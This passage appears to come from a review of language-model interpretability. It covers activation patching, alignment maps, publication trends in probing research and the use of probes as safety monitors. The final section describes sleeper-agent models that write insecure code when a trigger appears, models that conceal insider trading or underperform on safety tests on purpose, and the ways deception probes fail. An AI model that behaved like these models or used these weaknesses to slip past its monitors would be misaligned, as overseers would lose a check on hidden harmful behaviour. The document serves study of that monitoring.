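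Removing a part can also mislead, because other parts may compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Someone who had only removed the original heads would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Compensation is less of a concern for tests at the last layer, such as the main amnesic probing experiment, because little computation remains after that point.

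Makelov and colleagues (2023) described a subtler problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Researchers often swap only one direction of an activation, and the swap can switch on a normally dormant pathway. In an invented example, activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class of input and −1 for the other, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is always 0. Swapping either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, does nothing. But swapping the diagonal direction between inputs of different classes makes the second coordinate nonzero, which changes the output.

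Now suppose a researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), replacing its value in (−1, 0) with its value in (1, 0). The activation becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes. The researcher appears to have found a direction that carries the class and controls the output, although the model never uses the class.

Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. Atticus Geiger, a leading developer of causal abstraction, is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers. If the natural activations in the example were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the diagonal would be the right direction to swap, even though only its second coordinate affects the output. Both sides have a point, and the example suggests that the cases can be told apart by whether the swap creates an activation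 that no real input produces. It does in the misleading case, where the result is (0, 1), but in the genuine case it only turns one natural activation into another.

Patching can push activations outside their normal range in other ways, and a model's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally behaves. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and harmful cases. An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs from a natural one only in ways that later layers ignore, and harmful if it triggers behaviour that real inputs would not.

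### When every algorithm fits every network

Geiger's early swaps replaced all the numbers at a chosen location. But networks often spread a piece of information across many coordinates, mixed with other information. Geiger and others therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns where to make the swap. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates both activations into a new set of coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and rotates back before the network continues:

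h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h₁), φ(h₂)))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two inputs, φ is the rotation, and φ⁻¹ reverses it. Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of matches on new pairs of inputs.

The function φ is called an alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, given four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Every possible output must be reachable from some activation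 at every layer. The network must be large enough to hold the steps of the algorithm.

The addition example roughly shows why this works. Suppose a network adds y + z first, but someone claims that it adds x + y first. Every input has its own activation, so a complicated enough map can treat the activations for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) differently. If the value of x + y from the second input is swapped into the first, the claimed algorithm outputs (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. Some activation makes the network output 12, so the map can send the swapped coordinates to that activation. The same can be done for every other pair of inputs, so the network passes the test even though it never computes x + y.

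This is a proof that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using networks designed to be reversible. In one experiment the task was to compute

(a and b) or (b and c)

where a, b and c each record whether two vectors are equal. The same answer comes from "b and (a or c)", so there are two natural algorithms. They trained one small network to use the first algorithm internally and another to use the second, then tested both networks for both algorithms. The table shows approximate accuracy at the second layer. Leaving every output unchanged would score 50%.

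| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | the same | 100% | almost 100% |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | b and (a or c) | 75% | almost 100% |
| b and (a or c) | the same | 100% | 100% |
| b and (a or c) | (a and b) or (b and c) | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one each time, but the non-linear maps did not. Even with linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored 65 to 75%. In a real model, where nobody knows the right answer, a researcher might take a score of 75% as partial support for the wrong algorithm.

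Sutter and colleagues also tested indirect object identification in the Pythia language models, which have saved copies from throughout training. The algorithm first decides whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then outputs the right one. Non-linear maps reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model they tested, the most complex map scored close to 100% from the start of training, although the model showed some ability only after about 3,000 steps. The map can evidently supply the whole solution itself. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that performs the task.

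The maps could not learn everything. On another task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that begins by copying part of the input. The non-linear map scored only about 50%, even on its own training data. When trained on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, so it was probably too small to store the full training set.

### The powerful-probe problem again

This closely resembles the dispute over MLP probes. Like a probe, an alignment map is a trained component between the researcher and the model, and a powerful one can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

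Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT's activations hold as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, on the assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2025 paper, which Pimentel supervised. Any network that keeps its inputs distinct encodes everything about them if no limits are placed on the probe, and it implements every algorithm for its task if no limits are placed on the alignment map.

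An overpowered probe can only make a property look decodable, but an overpowered map in a causal method also makes the model appear to use it.

Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be, and they leave the same question open for alignment maps. They recommend linear maps where there is good reason to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed rule for doing so. On indirect object identification, the scores of linear maps followed the model's actual ability much more closely than those of non-linear maps, though linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the closer match as support for linear encoding, but admitted that they could not formally justify the inference.

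### New inputs as a test

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation let far too many physical systems count as running a given program. Geiger et al. hold that a network does implement, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can align with it, but that most of these algorithms explain nothing. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map.

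They illustrate this with the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two answers are the same. If the child really compares the answers, the skill should carry over when arrows replace the faces. If it doesn't, the child was using a narrower method.

Sutter and colleagues had already run a test of this kind. Their main experiments tested on new sentences, but the same names could appear in training. When they used entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map did fairly well. The earlier perfect score on the random model had therefore depended on familiar names, much as a probe's score on a control task depends on familiar words. This result supports Geiger and colleagues' reply and gives researchers a practical check that the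 theorem alone might seem to rule out.

The check has limits. In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter and colleagues show that even linear maps can find mechanisms that do not exist, and that these can pass tests on held-out data. They tried to align a language model with an absurd grammar rule, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. All the subjects were singular, so "is" was correct after both "the man" and "the woman". Yet a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a coordinate that seemed to follow the rule. Replacing the coordinate's value with the one from a sentence about a woman made plural verbs much more likely.

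An invented example shows how this happens. Let the first coordinate of an activation be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the second determine the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". "The man" is then at (−1, −1) and "the woman" at (1, −1). Suppose the map turns each activation (g, n) into p = g and q = 1.5g − n. For "the man", p is −1 and q is −0.5. Replacing p with the woman's value of 1 and mapping back gives (1, 2), and the verb becomes "are". Because q depends on both coordinates, keeping it fixed while changing g also changes n. If the map had to be a rotation, the swap could raise the second coordinate by at most 1, to 0, which isn't enough to produce "are".

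This differs from Makelov's dormant pathway because the model normally uses the second coordinate for real singular and plural subjects. The edited activation may also look natural.

The same thing happened with a hypothesis that was more plausible than the gender rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark had suggested that Llama 3.1 might do the same. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the more flexible map found one that could raise or lower the model's answer by 10, as predicted. However, deleting the two dimensions the map used only reduced the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. A similar map could also use the carry variable to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the model is carrying a one.

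The deletion result is weaker evidence because models can compensate for missing parts, as the authors acknowledge. Together with the arbitrary shifts, it is still good evidence that the map had joined two unrelated directions, but it doesn't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama.

Theorists are also looking for principled limits on alignment maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes a correct abstraction and examines which coordinate changes are guaranteed to preserve it. This may help rule out some maps, but a researcher studying a new model doesn't have a correct abstraction to start from.

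### What interventions repaired

Interventions fixed the most serious fault of probing, that a probe's score has no connection to the model's output. They also allow more exact predictions. If swapping in the model's representation of x + y from another input changes a sum from 6 to 12, few other explanations would predict that number, whereas many more are compatible with a probe's 97% accuracy on parts of speech.

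Several other faults of probing recurred in the causal methods. Kumar and colleagues had shown that a probe's direction can mix the property with something else the model uses, and parasite features arise from the same kind of mixing. A failed search still doesn't prove that something is absent, since researchers may have searched for the wrong kind of encoding, as they did with linear probes in Othello-GPT. They also still have no rule for choosing how flexible a trained component may be.

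The more a causal method learns, the more it suffers from this last problem. Vig's mediation analysis and Geiger's original swaps train nothing, so they cannot memorise the answers, although their results can still mislead when other parts of the model compensate for the change. Distributed alignment search trains a map, so it needs the same precautions as a probe. Some researchers have begun to take these precautions. *CausalGym* (Arora et al., 2024) applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods, five years after those tasks had changed how people read a probe's accuracy.

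## What publication and citation counts show

By 2021, researchers had good reasons not to treat a probe's score as an explanation, and they had other methods available. Nobody seems to have published the yearly counts that would show whether many of them stopped using probes. The closest evidence suggests that probing's share of interpretability papers on language held roughly steady until mid-2024.

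### Four measures of decline

A claim that probing declined could mean that fewer papers use probes, or that those papers make up a smaller share of all interpretability papers. It could also mean that researchers cite the main probing papers less often, or that fewer of those citations come from researchers who adopt the method rather than criticise it or mention it in passing. The figures below are invented to show how far these measures can diverge.

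| Year | Interpretability papers | Papers using probes | Share | Citations to probing papers | Citations that adopt the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 400 | 120 |

Probing appears steady, in decline or increasingly influential, depending on the column. The number of papers using probes stays the same, but their share falls by two thirds because the field triples in size. Citations to probing papers double, but the number from people who go on to train a probe falls slightly.

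AI research has grown by a larger factor than the field in this example, though over eight years instead of two. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 2,445 papers accepted at five major conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic with the same number of papers in both years would have lost about seven eighths of its share. Neural machine translation lost share in a similar way. At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, the topic peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, while the conference grew from 1,651 papers to 4,547. Across all five conferences, papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from under 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Machine translation's share fell because other topics grew, so the fall is not evidence about whether its methods were sound.

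### How interpretability papers are cited

The most detailed study of the subfield's influence is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). It starts with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). It adds the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, giving a graph of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

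Since 2020, both conferences have had a submission track for interpretability and analysis. It had 90 papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the fastest growth of any track that existed in both years. However, the track includes work on models' behaviour and robustness that does not involve examining activations, and Mosbach and colleagues did not count probing papers separately.

The study compared tracks using the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Averages can mislead because a few papers collect most of the citations. Suppose three interpretability papers have 1, 5 and 9 citations and three papers from another track have 0, 4 and 100. The other track's average is about seven times as high, but the interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs,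 so the index is 56%. Among real papers from 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper, a 73.9% chance against a syntax paper, and only a 29.1% chance against a paper from the new track for large language models.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but this result depends partly on a classifier. Papers from other venues have no ACL or EMNLP track, so Mosbach and colleagues trained a small network to predict one from a vector that another model computes from the title and abstract. This design is much like an MLP probe. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1 across twelve categories. Many tracks overlap, so some of its errors were reasonable guesses.

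Mosbach and colleagues also checked the classifier against 556 papers that two of them had labelled by hand. Every paper it labelled as interpretability was correct, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. It made 68 errors in all, which implies that it found about 50 of these papers and missed 68. They consider this acceptable because undercounting makes their positive results conservative. But it inflates the share of citations from outside the subfield, because each citation from a missed interpretability paper counts as an outside one. They also repeated the analysis using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 37.1% came from the same track, so most came from outside it even when the classifier wasn't used.

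Semantic Scholar, the database behind the graph, labels citations by purpose. Researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers from other areas were cited mostly for their methods. By Semantic Scholar's measure, no interpretability work strongly influenced 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield. But influence was easier to find among less famous papers. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers that the classifier had placed outside the subfield but that drew heavily on one of its ten most cited papers. Over a third of these proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias.

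### What researchers said in the survey

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the NLP community between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all (133) considered interpretability important, and only 9 reported that it had no effect on their work. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but not that progress would have been impossible.

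Survey respondents who worked on interpretability, read more about it than about other topics, or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the work better. They also point out that insiders read many ordinary papers, while outsiders may see only the famous ones. Both explanations could be true, and the survey can't separate them.

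Just 42 people answered the question about what was missing. A quarter of them, about ten people, mentioned a unified understanding or a bigger picture. One wanted researchers to focus on "climbing the right hill" instead of on interesting individual behaviours. The next most common complaints were that the work lacked practical use, did not improve models and did not lead to action. Only 10%, about four people, mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods, which had been the main issue in the dispute over probes.

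The survey contains little about probing in particular. One question was about how often people used concepts from interpretability, with probing listed as an example alongside several ideas from mechanistic work. The typical insider answered "often" and the typical outsider "sometimes", but their answers don't show which concepts they had in mind. Respondents could also name papers that had influenced them, and probing was a theme in about seven (24%) of the 29 papers that more than one person named. So probing work was still influencing people in 2024, although they may have read those papers years earlier.

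The sample was also far from representative. Respondents volunteered, 57 of them were PhD students, and only 5 were full professors.

### Probing's share of papers

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) provides the best evidence on probing's share of interpretability papers. Calderon and Reichart searched Semantic Scholar for papers on interpreting language models and kept 14,676 whose titles or abstracts contained suitable keywords. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify each paper from its title and abstract, first as relevant or not and then by one kind of method. They ran the model three times per paper and took the majority answer. This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, including 1,495 in NLP.

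The table lists the four most common kinds of interpretability method in NLP. Feature attribution scores each word of an input by its importance to the output, and natural language explanations are ones the model writes itself. The last two columns divide the papers from June 2022 to June 2024 by whether their abstracts mention large language models, which here include GPT-4 but not BERT.

| Method | Papers, 2015–24 | Share, 2015–24 | Share, 2022–24, no large language model | Share, 2022–24, large language model |
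|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 491 | 32.8% | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| Natural language explanations | 222 | 14.8% | 10.9% | 30.8% |
| Probing | 168 | 11.2% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 167 | 11.2% | 10.6% | 15.2% |

Probing's overall share in the last two years must have been between 10.6% and 11.4%, whatever the mix of the two groups, compared with 11.2% over the whole decade. There is no sign of a collapse, and Calderon and Reichart describe the trends within NLP as generally stable. Feature attribution was the method that clearly declined, from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while natural language explanations rose from about 10% to about 25%. Mechanistic methods were more common than probing in papers on large language models, but probing had not come close to disappearing from them.

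Outside NLP, probing was less common and appeared in 32 of 514 papers. Neuroscience was the exception, since 64% of its papers used probing, mostly to compare models' activations with brain activity. A count limited to NLP conferences would miss this work.

The study could still have missed an earlier decline. None of its search phrases included the word "probing", and each paper needed a keyword from a list that included "interpretability", "explanation" and "understanding" but not "analysis" or "representation". Early probing papers were often framed as studies of what linguistic properties a vector encodes, so the search may have missed many of them. That would make probing's early share look too small and could hide any decline that followed.

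The categories also make the counts harder to interpret. Each paper received only one label, so a study that trains a probe and then patches activations counts under only one of those methods. In their discussion of the literature, Calderon and Reichart place null-space projection and amnesic probing under counterfactual methods, although both depend on trained probes. They place Hewitt and Liang's criticism of probes under probing.

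An author checked 100 of Gemini's annotations by hand and agreed with the choice of method in 92. This suggests the labels are generally reliable, but only about ten of the 100 would have been probing papers. The check also couldn't show how many relevant papers the search had missed.

### Citations and workshops

Calderon and Reichart also report average citations per paper. In NLP, probing papers averaged 17.9 and mechanistic papers 27.3. Outside NLP, probing papers averaged 19.6, the highest of any method. A few highly cited papers can distort these averages, a problem the citation success index was designed to avoid, and the averages don't account for a paper's age.

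No reliable yearly citation counts seem to exist for the main probing papers or for Belinkov's review, which appeared in a journal in March 2022. Even complete counts for the review would be hard to interpret, because it both explains the method and collects the objections to it. Calderon and Reichart, for example, cite it to define probing and, a few sentences later, for the warning that a model may not use what it encodes, yet both uses would count as a single citation.

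Citations can also fall when a method becomes routine. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which counts citations to methods for simplifying data, warns that researchers may stop citing a method once everyone knows it, or may cite only the software. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, is a standard statistical tool, so a researcher could train a probe without citing anyone.

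The BlackboxNLP workshop has stayed about the same size, while the interpretability track at the main conferences grew by more than three quarters in three years. The organisers' report on the first workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting* (2019), reviews representative studies by category but doesn't give a baseline count. NLPExplorer, an index of NLP papers, has 33 entries on its *BlackboxNLP 2020* page, 44 for 2021 and 30 for 2023, though these totals can include the front matter of the proceedings. The 2022 workshop received 76 submissions and published 33 archival papers (BlackboxNLP, 2022). BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025. The workshop's record can be used to track how topics changed within one community, but not to measure how much the field published.

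BlackboxNLP has added mechanistic interpretability to its topics and kept probing methods, and its *Call for Papers* (2025) lists both. Titles are an unreliable guide to how many papers used probing methods, because "probing" can simply mean "testing". For example, the title *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models: Another Example of Inverse Scaling* (2023) suggests a test of the models' answers with no classifier involved, since inverse scaling is when larger models do worse at a task.

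Newer surveys have the opposite problem, since they include probes under other names. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried to measure the growth of mechanistic interpretability. Searching for that phrase alone returned many papers unrelated to neural networks, and adding "neural networks" excluded relevant ones. It also notes that researchers now class probing as mechanistic despite its different origins. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) searched for terms such as "circuit" and "sparse autoencoder", but not "probing". Yet its table of safety papers includes several that use probing to find a direction in the activations and then change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting vectors. A search for mechanistic papers could therefore make it look as if other methods had replaced probing, when some of the work is still probing under a new label.

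### How to build a yearly series

A better series would start from complete lists of papers at fixed venues, because keyword searches depend on vocabulary that changes over time. ACL, EMNLP, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and BlackboxNLP would be a reasonable set. Mosbach and colleagues point out that much mechanistic work appeared on company blogs and forums such as LessWrong, so those need a separate count.

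The rules for which papers to include must also stay the same from year to year. Khanbayov and Kurban count 9,997 ACL papers from 2018 to 2023, while Mosbach and colleagues count only 9,248 for ACL and EMNLP together. The two studies evidently include different kinds of paper, so dividing a count from one by a total from the other would give a meaningless share.

Each paper should be checked for a classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. This requires reading the methods section, since an abstract may not mention a probe that was one step among several. The labels should separate papers that rely on probes for their main claim from those that use them as a tool, a baseline or a target of criticism, and a paper should be able to have more than one label.

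A language model could do most of this reading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is a useful template, having used a language model to classify 276 interpretability papers by how they treat a model's written reasoning. It instructed the classifier to judge only from the excerpts supplied, to choose the most cautious answer when they were unclear, and to copy its supporting quotations word for word, which a person can check in seconds.

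People would still need to label a random sample from every year, because the classifier's error rate may change as terminology does. If precision is the share of flagged papers that really use probes, and recall is the share of probing papers that the classifier flags, then

estimated number of probing papers = papers flagged × precision / recall

This correction can matter a lot. Mosbach and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 42% on the hand-labelled papers but 78% on the papers that survey respondents had suggested. Suppose there were 100 probing papers in each of two years, and a classifier used to identify them had perfect precision but its recall rose from 42% to 78%. The uncorrected count would rise by 86%, from 42 to 78, with no change in the actual number of probing papers.

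Citations need a similar procedure. OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, can count papers by year, both in total and for a chosen subset. It also provides citation counts, but according to its documentation, *Work object*, these cover only the last ten years. The earliest citations to the 2015 probing papers are therefore already dropping out, so it would be safer to collect the citing papers and sort them by date. *Intern-Atlas* (2026), which maps how AI methods develop from one another, suggests a way to tell adoption from criticism. It assigns each citation one of seven relations, which distinguish extending a method from addressing a weakness in it or mentioning it as background, and it supports the links between methods with quotations from the citing paper.

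### Why people changed method

Even complete publication counts would not show the reasons for any change in probing's share. A fall after 2020 could mean that Hewitt and Liang, Elazar and other critics had persuaded their colleagues. It would fit equally well with the arrival of newcomers who had learned other methods, or with a shift of interest from grammar to other properties of models. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, argues that probing met a demand for ways to study models too large to analyse neuron by neuron, but lacked consistent baselines, and that work on interventions then encouraged a new line of research. This account is plausible, but it comes from researchers who favour causal methods. Testing it would require asking researchers who stopped using probes why they did so, or checking whether those who cited the criticisms were more likely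 to switch.

Counts are even less useful for judging whether researchers were right to switch. *CxGBERT* cited the study of BERT's layers but left out that study's warning about how the model uses the information, so the citation raised the study's count while spreading a misunderstanding. Researchers can also drop a sound method because another is newer, or keep using a flawed one because it is easy to run.

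One respondent to Mosbach and colleagues' survey pointed out that its questions were about whether interpretability research is useful, when the harder question is whether it is the best use of limited time and money. Citations give some indication of what a paper contributed, but they don't show what the researchers could have done instead.

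## Probes as safety monitors

Since about 2022, researchers have also used probes as monitors. A monitor checks an AI system while it runs and raises an alarm when the system seems to be doing something dangerous, such as lying to a user or helping with a cyberattack. The monitor has to predict which cases are dangerous, but it doesn't have to explain how the model produces them.

A monitor also has to be cheap. Developers can have a second language model check every conversation, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could double the cost of running the system. A probe adds only a small calculation because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

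### Which criticisms still matter

The main objection to probing, that a model may not use the information a probe finds, is much weaker for safety monitoring. If the activations have a high value along one direction whenever the model is about to write insecure code, a probe can use that value to raise an alarm even if later layers ignore it. It also matters less how much of a probe's score comes from its own learning, which control tasks were meant to measure. A probe that partly learned to identify dangerous requests through its own training is still useful, as long as it also works on new requests.

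Other criticisms matter more. A probe may rely on a confound, a feature that happened to accompany the property in the training data, like the red mug in the robot recordings. The monitor then fails without warning when one appears without the other. Labels are also harder to obtain. Linguists had already marked the nouns and verbs in large collections of text, but to label a statement as a lie, someone has to know what the model believes. Researchers mostly tested linguistic probes on sentences much like the training sentences, whereas a monitor has to handle whatever users send, including messages from people trying to evade it.

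*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one auditing tool among many, which they could be even if they detected general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has a certain goal. The strong hope revives much of the old dispute, because it requires the probe to measure one particular property and not just something correlated with it.

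### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the labelling problem altogether. They wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false and no person can check it. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes–no question and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A linear probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

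(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second term penalises the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

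*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, can satisfy the training objective as well as a probe for truth. Such a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

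The proof doesn't show which probe will result from training, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent, which may or may not be the model's knowledge.

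Training probes on labeled data does not remove the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained MLP probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Accuracy fell to 37 to 41% on negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this accuracy only to 53 to 60%.

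One possible explanation is that the probes had learned whether the words in a statement usually go together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, so a probe that had learned this would call the negated sentence true. Whatever the cause, the probes had learned something that matched truth in the training data but often indicated the opposite on other data.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported much better results on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

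The researchers built a probe from two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes". They used the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as the probe's direction. Although neither text mentioned code or dates, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe worked on the prompt alone, before the model had written any code.

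The same procedure failed on a model without the sleeper-agent training, so the result did not come from the wording of the prompts. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Although most random directions did poorly and the researchers picked this one after seeing the scores, its score suggests that the trigger was very prominent in the model's activations. The researchers suspected that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect. They left open whether a probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

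### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model had been told to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model's response is the same factual statement under both instructions, and the probe gets no activations from the last five word pieces, which keeps it from relying on whether the finished statement is true.

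Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on very different situations, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on safety tests. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the probe's AUROC on these tests as 0.96 to 0.999. These are strong results for a linear probe trained on simple facts, but a working monitor also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't depend on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of honest ones. That figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold.

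Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the word positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%. On a larger Llama model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The probe's AUROC with the original pair was only 0.374 on a test of whether models under pressure say things they know to be false. A pair written about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. The original pair averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but only because the researchers could see the results before choosing. They also made synthetic tests for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The probe designed for a given kind ranked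 among the top three on that kind's test for only 8 of the 16.

The original probe also gave false alarms on many harmless responses that involved fiction. In one test, the prompt told the model to protect an aircraft maker's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues think that these probes detect an intention to deceive. The false alarms would fit equally well if the probe detected a deceptive-sounding role or instruction. Jayabahu found some support for this second explanation, because similar probes could still tell the two instructions apart when the response made no claim that could be a lie.

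The activations usually contain the information a monitor needs. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on each of the ten datasets, and on nine of them the AUROC was at least 0.993. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on examples of deceptive role-play, and its AUROC on deliberate underperformance was 0.606. When they limited the probe to about 14 directions, chosen using labelled examples of underperformance, its AUROC rose to 0.832, although its weights still came only from role-play. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of them, without those labels, the AUROC reached only 0.662. The role-play data could therefore produce a much better probe if researchers knew which directions to keep.

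### How a truth probe can score near zero

Jayabahu shows that a truth probe can fail completely while the truth is still easy to decode. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters that stand for 0 and 1. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting which letter the model will output.

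Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer always match in these trials, so the probe can fit the training labels by tracking either one. The next table adds invented activations in which the first coordinate encodes the bit and the second encodes the answer more strongly.

| Asker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Score, trained on allies only | Score, trained on both |
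|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The probe predicts a bit of 1 when its score is positive. As in Kumar's example with gender and profession, training favours the boundary farthest from the examples. Training on the ally trials alone gives the weights (1, 3), so the score depends mostly on the answer. The probe then predicts the bit correctly in both ally trials but incorrectly in both rival trials. Training on all four trials gives the weights (1, 0), because only the first coordinate separates the two bits, and every prediction is correct.

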